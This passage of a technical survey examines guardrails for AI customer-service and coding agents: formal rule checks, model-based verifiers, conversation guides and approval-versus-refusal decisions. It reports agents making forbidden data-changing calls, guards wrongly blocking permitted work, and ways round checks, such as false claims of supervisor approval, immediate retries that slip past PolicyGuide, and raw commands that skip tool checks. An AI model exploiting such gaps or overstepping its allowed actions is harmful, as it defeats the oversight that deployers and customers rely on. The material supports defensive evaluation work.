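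The rules can also refer to the past, requiring that something happened at least once, happened at the previous step, or has remained true since some event. Sankar and colleagues needed 45 rules to cover the 43 agent tools in the three domains of τ²-bench.

The test used five Qwen models with 0.8 billion to 27 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Each model attempted the same 278 tasks with no guard, with LeanGuard denying tool calls without explanation, and with LeanGuard explaining its denials. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

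| Model | No guard | Bare denial | Denial with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 48.9 | 41.4 | 45.3 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 68.3 | 66.9 | 72.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 83.8 | 79.5 | 82.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 84.9 | 80.9 | 83.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 77.7 | 75.9 | 71.2 |
| All five | 72.7 | 68.9 | 70.9 |

Without a guard, the agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed data, in 28 of 1,390 conversations. The true number is probably higher, because customers' consent could not be checked afterwards. With LeanGuard, the agents made none, but this result was guaranteed because LeanGuard's own rules determined which calls counted as forbidden.

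A separate language model judged the conversations against the original written policy, which gives a less circular measure. It flagged violations in 9.7% of conversations without a guard and 6.5% of those with LeanGuard and feedback. Some of those flags were wrong because the judge could not see all the records that LeanGuard used.

Bare denials reduced overall task success by 3.8 percentage points, a statistically significant loss. With feedback, the overall loss was 1.8 points, which could be due to chance, but results varied by domain. Success fell by 7.9 points in retail and rose by about 2.5 points in both the airline and telecoms domains. One LeanGuard rule for retail was stricter than the benchmark's policy, which may explain part of the retail loss.

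Rules that are too restrictive can make an agent nearly useless. On DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, Sankar and colleagues gave the agents permission to read data but not to change it. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. In telecoms, where tasks rarely required changing data, success on ordinary tasks stayed at about 75%.

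### What happens after a denial

A bare denial tells the agent only that the call did not run. LeanGuard's feedback adds the rule that failed and a hint, such as to ask the customer for confirmation. This is often useful because most denied calls are not hopeless. Sankar and colleagues sorted the 1,613 calls that broke a policy rule in the τ²-bench runs by what the agent should have done instead:

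| What the agent should have done | Denials |
|---|---|
| Used one of its own tools | 534 |
| Completed an earlier step, such as identifying the customer | 298 |
| Changed the arguments | 252 |
| Obtained the customer's approval | 185 |
| Nothing, because the action was already done | 191 |
| Nothing, because the policy forbade the action | 153 |

Feedback reduced the number of blocked calls from 983 to 719. Agents also met the missing requirement and then completed the action more often, though still in only 9.1% of cases, compared with 5.5% after a bare denial. Task success rose from 68.9% with bare denials to 70.9% with feedback, but this difference could be due to chance.

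The largest model did worse with feedback than with bare denials, but the feedback was probably not responsible. With feedback, the model failed 43 tasks that it had solved with bare denials, but in 35 of them it never received a denial, and so received no feedback. Each model attempted each task only once per set-up, so some differences between the columns are due to chance.

Lean can also look for a correction without the model. It tries a short list of calls similar to the denied one and returns one that it can prove the policy allows. It found a correction for 88 of the 252 denials in which the call needed different arguments, usually in about two milliseconds. In 64 of the 88, the correction was to send a refund to the original payment method.

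Sankar and colleagues ran this search only after the conversations had ended, so they could not measure whether it would help agents complete more tasks. In a live version, LeanGuard would require the customer to confirm the corrected call before it ran, because the customer had agreed only to the original arguments.

### What a monitor can enforce

Some policies cannot be enforced by any check of this kind, however well written. In 2000, Fred Schneider studied monitors that watch a program and stop it before it breaks a rule. As Ray explains in *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), such monitors can enforce only safety properties. In this technical sense, a policy is a safety property if every violation becomes certain after a finite number of events, whatever happens next.

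Suppose the airline requires that when a customer asks for a person, the agent eventually calls one. However many turns pass without a call, the agent may still make it on the next turn. No finite record can show that the agent has broken the rule, so a monitor never has grounds to intervene.

If the airline instead requires the agent to call a person within two turns, a record of two turns without a call proves a violation. A monitor can prevent this by blocking any second reply that does not make the call, but it cannot force the agent to make it. If the agent keeps proposing other replies, the monitor will keep blocking them while the customer waits. The airline should therefore have ordinary code make the call when the agent does not.

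A monitor that can delay actions can enforce more policies. Edit automata, which Ligatti, Bauer and Walker described in 2005, can hold an action and release it later. Ray considers the policy that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. An edit automaton can hold the payment until the confirmation arrives, then release both. A check on tool calls has to decide immediately. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come and the check cannot take the money back, but blocking the payment may disrupt a session that would have complied.

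Ray proves a general version of this result. He requires that a check never let a forbidden sequence of actions through and never alter a permitted one. A check that decides before each action can meet both requirements only for safety properties, and only if it has enough memory to tell which histories are still acceptable. To enforce a daily refund limit, for example, it must store a running total for each customer. The proof assumes that the check receives correct information about relevant facts, such as whether an email contains personal data. Letting the check rewrite calls does not extend the range of policies it can enforce.

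Agent-C's After rules make the end of the session the deadline for a required action. "Send a receipt eventually" becomes "send a receipt before the session closes", so a finite record can show a violation. A check that runs only when the agent calls a tool cannot detect a call the agent never makes. Zwerdling and colleagues acknowledge that ToolGuard cannot catch an agent that should cancel a flight but never tries to. Kang and colleagues argue that compliance includes required steps before or outside the action that a check guards.

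More expressive rules are also harder to analyse. A deployer might want a program to find rules that can never block anything, since these are probably mistakes. Ray shows that no program can do this reliably if the rule language has two counters that can go up and down and be tested for zero. It becomes possible under tighter restrictions, for example if counters can only go up and rules can only compare them with fixed limits. Such a language can still express spending caps and requirements to identify a customer first.

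### Where the guarantee ends

These guarantees apply to the rule as written in code, which may differ from the policy the company intended. To measure how often the translation from policy to rule goes wrong, Yu and colleagues had an open 26-billion-parameter model turn the airline and retail policies of τ²-bench into candidate rules. Structural defects appeared in 37% of the 79 airline candidates and 13% of the 53 retail candidates.

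One candidate rule for retail turned the instruction to identify the customer first into a ban on all tools until the agent had done so. The ban included the two tools that identify customers, so the agent could never have used any tool. Several candidate rules for the airline required the customer's confirmation even for lookups, such as checking a flight's status. A larger model also made mistakes, including a rule that would have blocked all 14 airline tools until the agent performed an identity check for which the airline has no tool.

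Simple checks can catch these defects by comparing each rule with the list of tools and their arguments, but they cannot detect a rule that has the wrong meaning. In telecoms, the policy required the agent to make sure a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The model wrote a rule that blocked payment requests when a bill was overdue, which is when the agent should send them. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying old conversations, where the rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests in successful runs. This method requires recordings in which the agent usually acted correctly.

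Yu and colleagues tested the corrected rules, measuring violations with a separate encoding of the policy. With the corrected rules, the share of data-changing calls that broke the policy in the airline domain fell from 66.3% to 2.6%, and PASS^4 rose significantly. The agent also made far fewer data-changing calls, 116 instead of 353.

Other attempts at automatic translation had mixed results. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write AgentSpec rules for household robots. About 96% of the actions these rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules missed 29% of the hazards. Kamath and colleagues found that rules written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the same as their own rules on the retail tasks, although Claude's rules included some unnecessary checks. A language model also drafted LeanGuard's policies, which people corrected by hand, but Lean's proofs would not reveal a mistake that those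 reviewers missed.

The guarantee also fails if the agent can perform an action without triggering the check. If the airline's agent could run commands on a server, it might change the booking database without calling the cancellation function. In the DTap tests, LeanGuard blocked 2,728 general commands because it could not determine their effects. A coding agent relies on such commands, so blocking them all would be impractical. Deployers therefore have to test for ways to bypass the check.

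The check also does not cover the agent's replies to the customer, so it can block a forbidden refund but can't stop the agent from falsely promising one. For attacks that worked entirely through the agent's replies, LeanGuard reduced the success rate only from 41.0% to 30.2%.

Some conditions also depend on the conversation. The booking record shows whether a customer has insurance, but the reason for cancelling usually comes from the customer. Someone or something has to decide whether "my mother is in hospital" is a reason the policy covers. If the airline offers a form with a fixed list of reasons, the check can read the answer directly, but the customer may still choose the wrong one.

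Confirmation raises the same difficulty. A button that shows the exact cancellation and its refund would give the check a clear record, but many agents have only the chat. LeanGuard's τ²-bench tests used a separate model call to read the dialogue instead of a confirmation screen. It sometimes recorded consent incorrectly, in one case omitting the customer's limit on what to pay. Agent-C's tests relied on a tool that records the customer's approval in the trace. If the agent mistook "yes, I see" for agreement and called that tool, the check would have counted the action as confirmed.

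## Checking actions with a model that reads the conversation

Some policy conditions can't be checked from the tool call alone. The airline agent's call to cancel a booking contains the same function name and booking number whether the customer has read the details and said yes or has only asked how refunds work. The policy also requires the agent to ask whether the customer wants travel insurance when it sells a ticket, so a booking without insurance is fine if the customer declined it but breaks the policy if the agent never asked.

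Kang and colleagues express this limit as a formula. Let *A* be the proposed call, *H* everything that happened before it, and *p* the probability that the call complies with the policy, given both. A check that sees only *A* must give the same estimate whatever the history, so its expected squared error is at least

E[*p*(1 − *p*)] + E[Var(*p* | *A*)].

The term with *p*(1 − *p*) is the error that remains even with the full history, and the variance term is the error added by ignoring the history. Suppose half of a set of identical cancellation calls follow a clear yes and the other half don't. Then *p* is always 1 or 0, so the error would be zero with the history, but a check given only the call can do no better than guess ½, for an error of ¼.

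Kang and colleagues count 29 of the 43 requirements in the airline policy (67%) as depending on the dialogue or on an earlier lookup. Reclassifying three borderline cases would lower this to 60%. In their later work on PolicyGuide, they classify all 28 of the retailer's requirements and 49 of the telecoms company's 50 this way.

These figures overstate the need for a model, because most rule checks have access to more than the call. The airline catalogue labels 10 of the 29 requirements as needing only a lookup, such as whether the customer has already flown part of the trip, and code connected to the booking database can check those. The other 19 involve the dialogue, though code could also check a few of them, such as the rule that the agent makes one tool call at a time.

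### How PolicyGuard checks a call

PolicyGuard verifies conditions of this kind. During set-up, a language model sorts the agent's tools into those that change data and those that only read it. It then writes a checklist for each tool that changes data, and another model call compares the checklists with the policy.

When the agent calls one of these tools, the software holds the call and sends it to the verifier with the policy, the checklist and the conversation so far, including tool results. The verifier marks each requirement as met or not met, then passes or blocks the call. A block includes a message to the agent of one to three sentences explaining what is missing. Lookups run without a check.

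For the airline's cancellations, the verdicts might look like this:

| Requirement | Disputed booking, 30 hours old | Eligible booking, 20 hours old |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has the customer's ID and the booking number | Met | Met |
| The customer has given a reason | Met | Met |
| The customer has not flown any part of the trip | Met | Met |
| At least one of the four conditions holds | Not met | Met |
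| The agent has listed the details and received a "yes" | Not met | Not met |
| Verdict | Block: "No condition for cancelling applies. Explain this to the customer." | Block: "List the booking details and ask the customer to confirm." |

In the eligible case, the agent asks for confirmation, the customer agrees, and the agent repeats the call. The verifier now finds the "yes" in the conversation and passes the call.

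In the disputed case, the verifier also reads the story about a colleague on the phone, though it is prompted to accept facts only from tool results, not from the customer. Kang and colleagues tested this instruction with simulated customers who claimed that a supervisor named Mark had already approved their requests. Without this claim, a GPT 5.4 agent with PolicyGuard passed all 24 refusal tasks in all four attempts. With the claim, it passed 21, while an agent without a guard passed 18. Some of the drop from 24 to 21 may be chance, but such claims have no effect on a rule check.

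The checklists contain mistakes. Kang and colleagues compared them with the airline policy by hand and found that they fully covered 34 of the 43 requirements, partly covered eight and omitted one, the ban on changing cabin class after part of the trip. Five of the 48 checklist items were stricter than the policy. To limit the effect of these mistakes, the prompt tells the verifier to treat the policy as the authority and the checklist as advice.

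### Results on the airline tasks

Kang and colleagues ran the 50 airline tasks four times with each of three agents, using the same model as agent and verifier. For comparison, they tested ToolGuard, which checks calls with generated code. The table gives PASS^4, then the number of refusal tasks (out of 24) and action tasks (out of 26) that the agent passed in all four attempts.

| Agent | No guard | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
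|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46% (18, 5) | 52% (21, 5) | 58% (24, 5) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% (23, 13) | 58% (24, 5) | 78% (24, 15) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% (18, 6) | 44% (19, 3) | 60% (24, 6) |

PolicyGuard made the agents better at refusing, and every agent passed all the refusal tasks with it. Results barely changed on the action tasks, where customers were entitled to what they asked for.

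ToolGuard also improved refusals, but it blocked so many legitimate changes that the number of action tasks Sonnet completed reliably fell from 13 to 5. The share of single attempts that succeeded fell for all three agents, but GPT 5.4's PASS^4 rose because its results became more consistent across attempts.

The comparison doesn't settle whether code or a model makes the better check. Zwerdling and colleagues designed ToolGuard so that guards can receive the conversation, but the guards in this test didn't receive it. With it, they might have blocked fewer legitimate changes.

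The estimates are also imprecise because there were only 50 tasks. The 95% interval for PolicyGuard's gain over no guard is 2 to 24 percentage points for GPT 5.4 and 0 to 26 for Gemini. For Sonnet, Kang and colleagues ran four more attempts per task, compared average success instead, and found a gain of 4 points, with an interval of 0.5 to 7.5.

Pooling the three agents' results gives firmer evidence that PolicyGuard helps with refusal tasks. In 13 cases, an agent passed a refusal task in all four attempts only with PolicyGuard, and no agent did so only without it. For action tasks, the counts were seven and five, which is consistent with no effect. In the other two domains, where Kang and colleagues tested only GPT 5.4, PolicyGuard raised PASS^4 by one task out of 114 in each.

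### What the verifier needs to see

Kang and colleagues tested how much the dialogue mattered by using a simpler verifier that had the policy but no checklist. When the verifier could read the dialogue, the GPT 5.4 agent succeeded in 26% of its attempts at action tasks. When they removed the messages between customer and agent, leaving the verifier only the tool calls and results, none of the 104 attempts succeeded.

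This result is not very surprising, because the policy requires an explicit "yes" before any change and the verifier is instructed to treat a step as missing unless there is evidence for it. A verifier that follows both rules must block everything when the customer's words are removed. The test confirms that this verifier depends on the dialogue, but it doesn't show that every check without dialogue is useless. ToolGuard's code had no access to the dialogue either, and GPT 5.4 still passed five action tasks in all four attempts with it.

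The checklist also affected the agent's success rate, which was 43% with no guard, 26% with the simpler verifier, and 44% when that verifier also had the checklist. A checklist without the policy did worse, at 29%, because the verifier lacked the information to identify items that didn't apply.

A separate verifier also worked better than self-review. When GPT 5.4 reviewed its own calls with the same policy and checklist, its PASS^4 rose by 4 points, compared with 12 for PolicyGuard.

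Even the full version sometimes applied the rules too literally. In one task, a customer wrote, "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead". The Gemini verifier blocked the change because the reply was not the single word "yes". The unguarded agent had passed this task in all four attempts, and the guarded agent passed it once. In another task, the verifier required the agent to formally offer insurance to a customer who had already declined it.

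The checks also take time. With GPT 5.4 as the verifier, the median delay for a call that passed was 7.9 seconds, and the average conversation lengthened from 32 to 45 seconds. A smaller verifier, GPT 5.4-mini, cut the median delay to 2.6 seconds and still raised PASS^4 from 46% to 52%.

### Guiding the whole conversation

PolicyGuard acts only when the agent tries to change data, which is too late to enforce some rules. Suppose a telecoms customer can't send picture messages. The support manual requires the agent to check that the phone has service, then mobile data, then the right messaging settings. The customer makes the repairs on their own phone, so the agent may never call a tool that PolicyGuard checks.

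Kang and colleagues found that 27 of the 50 telecoms requirements depend on the order of steps in this way, compared with 2 of 43 for the airline and 1 of 28 for the retailer. PolicyGuide is built for such rules and tracks each request on a graph of the policy. A language model writes the graph in advance, and it has 127 nodes for telecoms and 158 for the airline. Before the agent answers each customer message, the verifier uses the conversation and tool results to update which steps are complete for every open request. It then tells the agent to do the first incomplete step.

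If an agent tries to book a flight as soon as a customer asks for one, PolicyGuide sends it back to ask for the customer's ID, then to load the profile, search for flights and so on, until every step before the booking is complete.

The table shows PASS^4 for GPT 5.4.

| Domain | No guard | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46% | 58% | 62% |
| Retail | 60% | 61% | 61% |
| Telecoms | 19% | 20% | 61% |

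In telecoms, the gain over using no guard is large even at the low end of its interval (32 to 53 points). In retail, the interval includes zero, so the gain could be chance. PolicyGuide's lead over PolicyGuard on the airline tasks could also be chance. From PolicyGuard to PolicyGuide, the number of action tasks completed reliably rose from five to nine, while the number of reliable refusals fell from 24 to 22.

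In telecoms, the large improvement required both the graph and the separate verifier. On a subset of 40 tasks, PASS^4 was 25% with neither, 33% when the agent had the graph in its own prompt, 35% when a separate verifier worked from the written policy alone, and 68% when a separate verifier used the graph.

Even with PolicyGuide, the agent sometimes solved the customer's problem without following the required procedure. In 160 telecoms conversations, it solved the problem 142 times but followed every required step in order only 90 times. Without a guard, the figures were 79 and 28.

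The telecoms gain might be smaller with a stronger agent. Without help, GPT 5.4 succeeded in only 38% of single attempts, while Sierra reports 80% or more for frontier models. Conversations took between five and six times as long with PolicyGuide, and the guide cost about $0.40 per airline conversation.

PolicyGuide is also easier to get past than PolicyGuard. It intercepts the first unauthorised change after each customer message and corrects the agent, but then intercepts no more until the customer writes again. When Kang and colleagues forced an immediate retry in 13 saved conversations, all 13 went through. PolicyGuide also lets changes through if its verifier crashes. An airline that used it would still need a binding check on the cancellation function.

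### Guards that accept any written policy

PolicyGuard and PolicyGuide both need preparation for each new policy. Some developers instead train a model to check a conversation against whatever rules the deployer supplies in plain language. The deployer only has to edit the rules to change what the guard enforces. The guard described in *AdaGuard* (2026) returns a short analysis and the identifiers of any broken rules. The verdict can depend on a rule's exact wording. For example, a failed attempt to delete a file breaks a rule against trying to delete files but not a rule against deleting them.

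This flexibility is useful only if the guard applies the rules it receives. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) tested this in *LPG* by changing the order of the rules, which should make no difference. They gave four models the same cases with the rules in several orders, including original, reversed and random.

| Model | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, changed order | Consistent verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
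| Qwen3-4B | 75.6% | 72.8% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-4B with written reasoning | 77.3% | 77.7% | 89.1% |
| GuardReasoner-3B | 60.7% | 67.1% | 65.7% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.7% | 74.2% | 86.7% |

DynaGuard, a model trained specifically to apply rules supplied by users, lost 7.4 percentage points. Average accuracy can also hide changes in individual verdicts. Qwen3-4B with written reasoning was about equally accurate in both conditions, yet about one verdict in nine was inconsistent.

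Li and colleagues also took conversations that broke a rule and deleted that rule from the policy, so that the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B changed its verdict in 64% of cases, or 82% when it wrote out its reasoning. DynaGuard changed its verdict in only 36% and still flagged the rest as violations. If an airline relaxed its refund policy, such a guard could keep enforcing the old one.

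Written reasoning made the verdicts more reliable but much slower. Qwen3-4B averaged 0.24 seconds per verdict without it and 8.4 seconds with it. Li and colleagues therefore trained a model to do most of its reasoning in ten internal steps that produce no text, then write only the verdict and the numbers of the broken rules. The training data rarely repeated a list of rules, so that the model could not learn to rely on a rule's position in the list.

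The resulting model took 0.75 seconds and averaged 84.5% accuracy on two benchmarks, compared with 76.7% for DynaGuard-8B. Almost all of this lead came from one benchmark, and Li and colleagues had trained their model on that benchmark's training portion. On the other, a set with shuffled and deleted rules, the two models scored 72.2% and 71.8%.

### Long policies and exceptions

Larger models also struggle with long policies. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,000 conversations and asked them to list every rule that each conversation broke. With about 16 independent rules per policy, GPT-5.5 gave exactly the right list in 54.0% of cases. This fell to 35.3% when the policies also had exceptions and conditional requirements, and to 12.9% when the rules used invented concepts defined in the policy.

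A typical conversation broke about six rules, and a model failed if it missed any of them. A guard that only has to allow or block a cancellation has an easier job. The types of error are still relevant, because most company policies contain exceptions. Models often noticed one phrase that matched an exception and applied it, overlooking other details that ruled it out. At the airline, a verifier might see the word "insurance" and allow a cancellation for a reason the insurance doesn't cover.

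Asking about one rule at a time helped small guard models most. On a score that also gives credit for nearly correct lists, the open model GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B rose from 23.6% to 52.4%, while GPT-5.5 rose only from 54.2% to 55.5%. Zhang and colleagues had arranged the relevant parts of the policy for each question in advance, much as PolicyGuard's checklist does. A different system also called *AdaGuard* (2026) goes further and instructs its model to ignore its verdicts on all other policies. This should work well only if each policy contains its own exceptions.

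### Flexibility against repeatability

Rule checks are perfectly repeatable. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, measured how far models fall short of this when they judge records of agents' actions. They ran each case three times with an identical prompt, then again with rewritten policies that three annotators had certified as equivalent. To isolate the effect of the wording, they calculated

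excess flips = (verdicts that change after a rewrite) − (verdicts that change on an identical rerun).

Four inexpensive models gave different verdicts on identical reruns 0.7% to 6.8% of the time. Among policy rewrites that preserved meaning, moving exceptions from the rules they modified to a section at the top was the most disruptive for three of the four models. It produced 9.1% excess verdict changes with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 6.4% with Claude Haiku 4.5. The models also responded to real changes in meaning. When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, 32% to 71% of verdicts changed, almost all from "unsafe" to "safe".

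The frontier model GPT-5.6-sol showed no excess flips, so careful wording may matter less with the best models. But identical reruns of it still gave different results 6.3% of the time.

Such variation gives persistent customers an advantage. If a verifier has a 5% chance of wrongly approving a forbidden cancellation, and each attempt is independent, a customer who tries ten times has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not fully independent, so the true figure would probably be lower. A mistake in a rule check is worse in one respect, since anyone who discovers it can exploit it every time. But the airline can reproduce that mistake, fix the code and confirm that the fix works.

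Wording can also affect the translation of a policy into code. *Text2NGAC* (2026) describes a system that uses several language models to turn written access policies into formal rules. Its accuracy was 7.9 points lower on paraphrased policies, but the test had only 38 items, so the true drop could be anywhere from zero to about 20 points. This translation happens once, before deployment, and people can inspect the result, whereas a verifier interprets the policy again at every call.

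Code isn't always better than a model at reading conversations, either. *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026) compared a model with code for checking details in recorded calls, such as whether a voice agent had stated the correct payment. Where they disagreed, the model was right seven times and the code eight times. The code's mistakes all came from parsing speech, where "sixty-five fifty-two" can mean $65.52. When the model was wrong, it had overlooked evidence or given inconsistent verdicts.

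### Dividing the conditions

The choice between code and a verifier is best made separately for each condition. At the airline, the division could look like this:

| Condition | Suitable check | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The booking is less than 24 hours old | Code | The database has the time of booking |
| The customer has not flown any part of the trip | Code | The database has the flight records |
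| Refunds stay below a daily limit | Code | The check can keep a running total |
| The customer agreed to this cancellation | Code with a confirmation button, otherwise a verifier | In a chat, agreement can take many forms |
| The agent offered insurance and the customer answered | Verifier | The evidence is in the dialogue |
| The insurance covers the customer's reason | Verifier, or a person if the sum is large | Customers describe their reasons in their own words |
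| The agent offered compensation only after the customer asked for it | Verifier | The order of the messages matters, and so does their meaning |

Code should run first, since it takes milliseconds, and its denials should be final. The verifier then needs to check only what is left. If the code already checks the booking's age correctly, having the verifier check it too can only add delay and false blocks.

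Two of PolicyGuard's mistakes show why the verifier should not be the final check on facts in a database. In one, it accepted the agent's claim that a customer's gift card would cover a fare difference. In the other, it accepted a flight that didn't exist. Neither mistake did any harm, because the booking system's code rejected both transactions. The airline's cancellation function has no such check, so a similar mistake there would have cancelled the ticket.

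## Deciding whether an action runs, waits for approval or is refused

Rule checks and verifiers usually either allow or block a tool call, but for some actions neither is appropriate. Suppose a developer tells a coding agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work in a code repository), and the agent tries to delete branches from the server that the whole team uses. The developer may want this, or may want to remove only the copies on their own machine. The guardrail can hold the call and ask the developer whether to proceed, since blocking it might stop work the developer asked for and allowing it might destroy a colleague's work.

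Asking for approval interrupts someone, though, and it prevents harm only if that person notices what is wrong with the action. Whether to ask therefore depends on the person as well as the action.

### When asking pays

Let *p* be the chance that the action is unwanted, *H* the harm if an unwanted action runs, *A* the cost of interrupting someone, and *r* the chance that the person catches an unwanted action. Running the action without asking has an expected cost of *pH*. Asking always costs *A*, and an unwanted action still gets through if the person misses it, so the expected cost is *A* + *p*(1 − *r*)*H*. Asking is cheaper when

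*A* + *p*(1 − *r*)*H* < *pH*, which simplifies to *p* × *r* × *H* > *A*.

Suppose, for illustration, that a wrong deletion costs $5,000 to repair and an interruption costs $1 of a developer's time. If the developer catches 90% of unwanted actions, asking is worthwhile once *p*, the probability that the action is unwanted, exceeds 1/(0.9 × 5,000), or about 0.02%. If the developer catches only 13.6%, the rate Anthropic measured among paid testers in a study described below, the threshold rises to about 0.15%. A guardrail should therefore ask less often when developers are less attentive, because each question prevents fewer unwanted actions.

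The same reasoning shows when to refuse. Refusing an action that the user wanted also has a cost, *V*, so the expected cost of refusing is (1 − *p*)*V*. If *V* is $50 in the same example, the cheapest choice depends on *p* as follows:

| Chance that the person catches an unwanted action | Run | Ask | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Below 0.02% | 0.02% to 8.9% | Above 8.9% |
| 13.6% | Below 0.15% | 0.15% to 1.1% | Above 1.1% |

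An inattentive reviewer shrinks the range from both sides. More actions should run without a question, and more should stop without one.

Whom the system asks also matters. A supervisor at the airline may well catch the problem with the disputed cancellation, but the customer wants the refund, so if the system asks the customer, *r* is zero and asking is not justified at any value of *p*.

The rule ignores the chance that a person rejects an action the user needs. It also treats *r* as fixed, although each approval request may reduce the attention people give to the next. Applying the rule requires an estimate of *p*, because a tool call does not include its value.

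### Three outcomes in Safety Sentry

Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, trained a small model to choose between running an action, asking a person and refusing. The model should refuse actions that are unacceptable whatever the user wants, such as sending internal data to an outsider or wiping an audit log. It should ask when an action is not harmful in itself but it is unclear from the record what the user wants or is authorised to do. Examples are a payment with no amount, a file name that matches two files, and an announcement to the whole company.

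This scheme also calls for a question when someone relays authority second-hand, as in the customer's story about a colleague on the phone. But the airline's policy already forbids that cancellation, so a rule check should refuse it before it reaches the model. Asking would make sense only if the airline let supervisors grant exceptions.

Before each tool call, Safety Sentry receives notes about the user's preferences, the user's task, the type of application, earlier actions and their results, and the proposed call. It writes its reasoning, a decision and a short explanation. If it decides to ask, it also writes the question.

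Chen and colleagues assembled 9,203 labelled steps for training and testing. About half came from agents working in real business software that the researchers ran themselves, including a ticketing system and a password store. The rest came from five public benchmarks. Two language models labelled every step, and the researchers settled the cases where the models disagreed and checked the whole test set.

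The deployer can adjust how readily the guard asks. If "refuse" is the most probable decision, the guard refuses, whatever the setting. Otherwise it calculates

*q* = *p*(execute) / [*p*(execute) + *p*(ask)]

and runs the action if *q* is at least as high as a threshold, τ. If *q* is lower, it asks.

For example, the model might assign a probability of 0.45 to executing an action, 0.35 to asking and 0.20 to refusing. Refusal is not the most probable decision, so *q* = 0.45/(0.45 + 0.35) = 0.5625. The action runs if the deployer has set τ to 0.5, and waits for a person's approval if τ is 0.7.

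A weakness of the formula is that it ignores the probability of refusal unless that probability is the highest. If the model assigns 0.40 to executing, 0.21 to asking and 0.39 to refusing, *q* is about 0.66. With a threshold of 0.65, the action runs, even though the model assigned almost the same probability to refusing it.

A deployer also cannot use the cost rule's threshold directly, because *q* measures how strongly the model prefers one label to another, not the chance that the user wants the action, and the labels already partly reflect harm. Chen and colleagues chose their main threshold, 0.68, by minimising the sum of two error rates, which treats both errors as equally bad. In the example above, failing to ask could cost $5,000 and asking needlessly $1, so the developer would want a higher threshold.

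### Over-asking and under-asking

The over-asking rate is the share of actions the guard asks about, among those that should run. The under-asking rate is the share of actions that run without a question, among those that call for one. Neither rate includes mistakes about refusal, so the table also shows how many of the actions that called for refusal each model refused.

| Model | Correct decisions | Over-asking | Under-asking | Correct refusals |
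|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Sentry | 91.0% | 5.1% | 5.0% | 92.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.7% | 13.5% | 14.8% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.0% | 8.7% | 29.5% | 69.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.8% | 8.3% | 27.5% | 52.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.6% | 3.7% | 57.8% | 61.0% |

Safety Sentry, with 4 billion parameters, was more accurate overall than every larger model in the table. DeepSeek-V3's results show why both error rates are necessary. It asked the fewest needless questions, but ran more than half of the actions it should have asked about.

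The comparison favours Safety Sentry because it was trained on 7,767 steps with the same kinds of labels, and the larger models were not. The line between running an action and asking first is partly a matter of convention, which the larger models had to infer from instructions. Chen and colleagues therefore kept one service, an email system, out of the training data. On its 198 steps, Safety Sentry was right 85.4% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 80.8%, a difference of nine steps. Safety Sentry's over-asking rose to 16.5%, while its under-asking rose only to 7.7%.

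The low under-asking rate also varied between training runs. A separately trained copy had a rate of 16.0% on the original test, although its overall accuracy was still 89.5%. A deployer who trains such a guard should measure this rate on the copy that will run.

Safety Sentry adapted well to individual users. Chen and colleagues built pairs of cases that differed only in a note about the user, such as a wish to confirm every irreversible change. The difference in the note changed the correct decision. Safety Sentry decided 87.0% of the cases with notes correctly, compared with 56.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. In a separate test, contradictory or outdated notes reduced Safety Sentry's accuracy from 87% to 81%. Safety Sentry added 1.57 seconds to each step, while the agent's own work took 3.75 seconds.

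The guard needed to ask a person about roughly a third of the test steps, but the share is probably far smaller in ordinary use, so most questions could be needless, just as most blocks can be wrong. If 1% of actions needed a question and the rest should run, a guard with Safety Sentry's error rates would ask about five needless questions for every useful one. A person who has to approve that many harmless actions may stop reading the requests closely.

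### Approval fatigue

People call this loss of attention "approval fatigue", and the design of many agents encourages it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compared 15 production systems and found that most ask for approval of individual commands or calls. A long coding session can involve hundreds of these.

Some users turn off approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents' problems with files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, actions were approved automatically, for example because the user had switched on a "YOLO mode" that allows everything. In 31, the system asked for approval but gave the user too little information to judge the action. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the file to run.

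Usage figures for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, fit this account. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of the agent's permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with these requests switched off. A high approval rate does not prove inattention, since a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all requests if nearly all were harmless. But users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented before starting work. They seem more willing to consider one plan for a whole task than many requests about single commands, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

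People do not always approve so readily. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions. The tasks required 11 of the actions. The other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or posting publicly that the user was travelling. Yan compared three arrangements:

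- Participants who approved or rejected every action blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones.
- A model ran eight actions by itself and asked about ten, including all seven excessive ones. Participants in this group blocked 53.9%.
- Participants who set rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never", ended up blocking about 40%.

The rules did little because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Yan later added participants only to the group that set rules, so assignment to the groups was not fully random.

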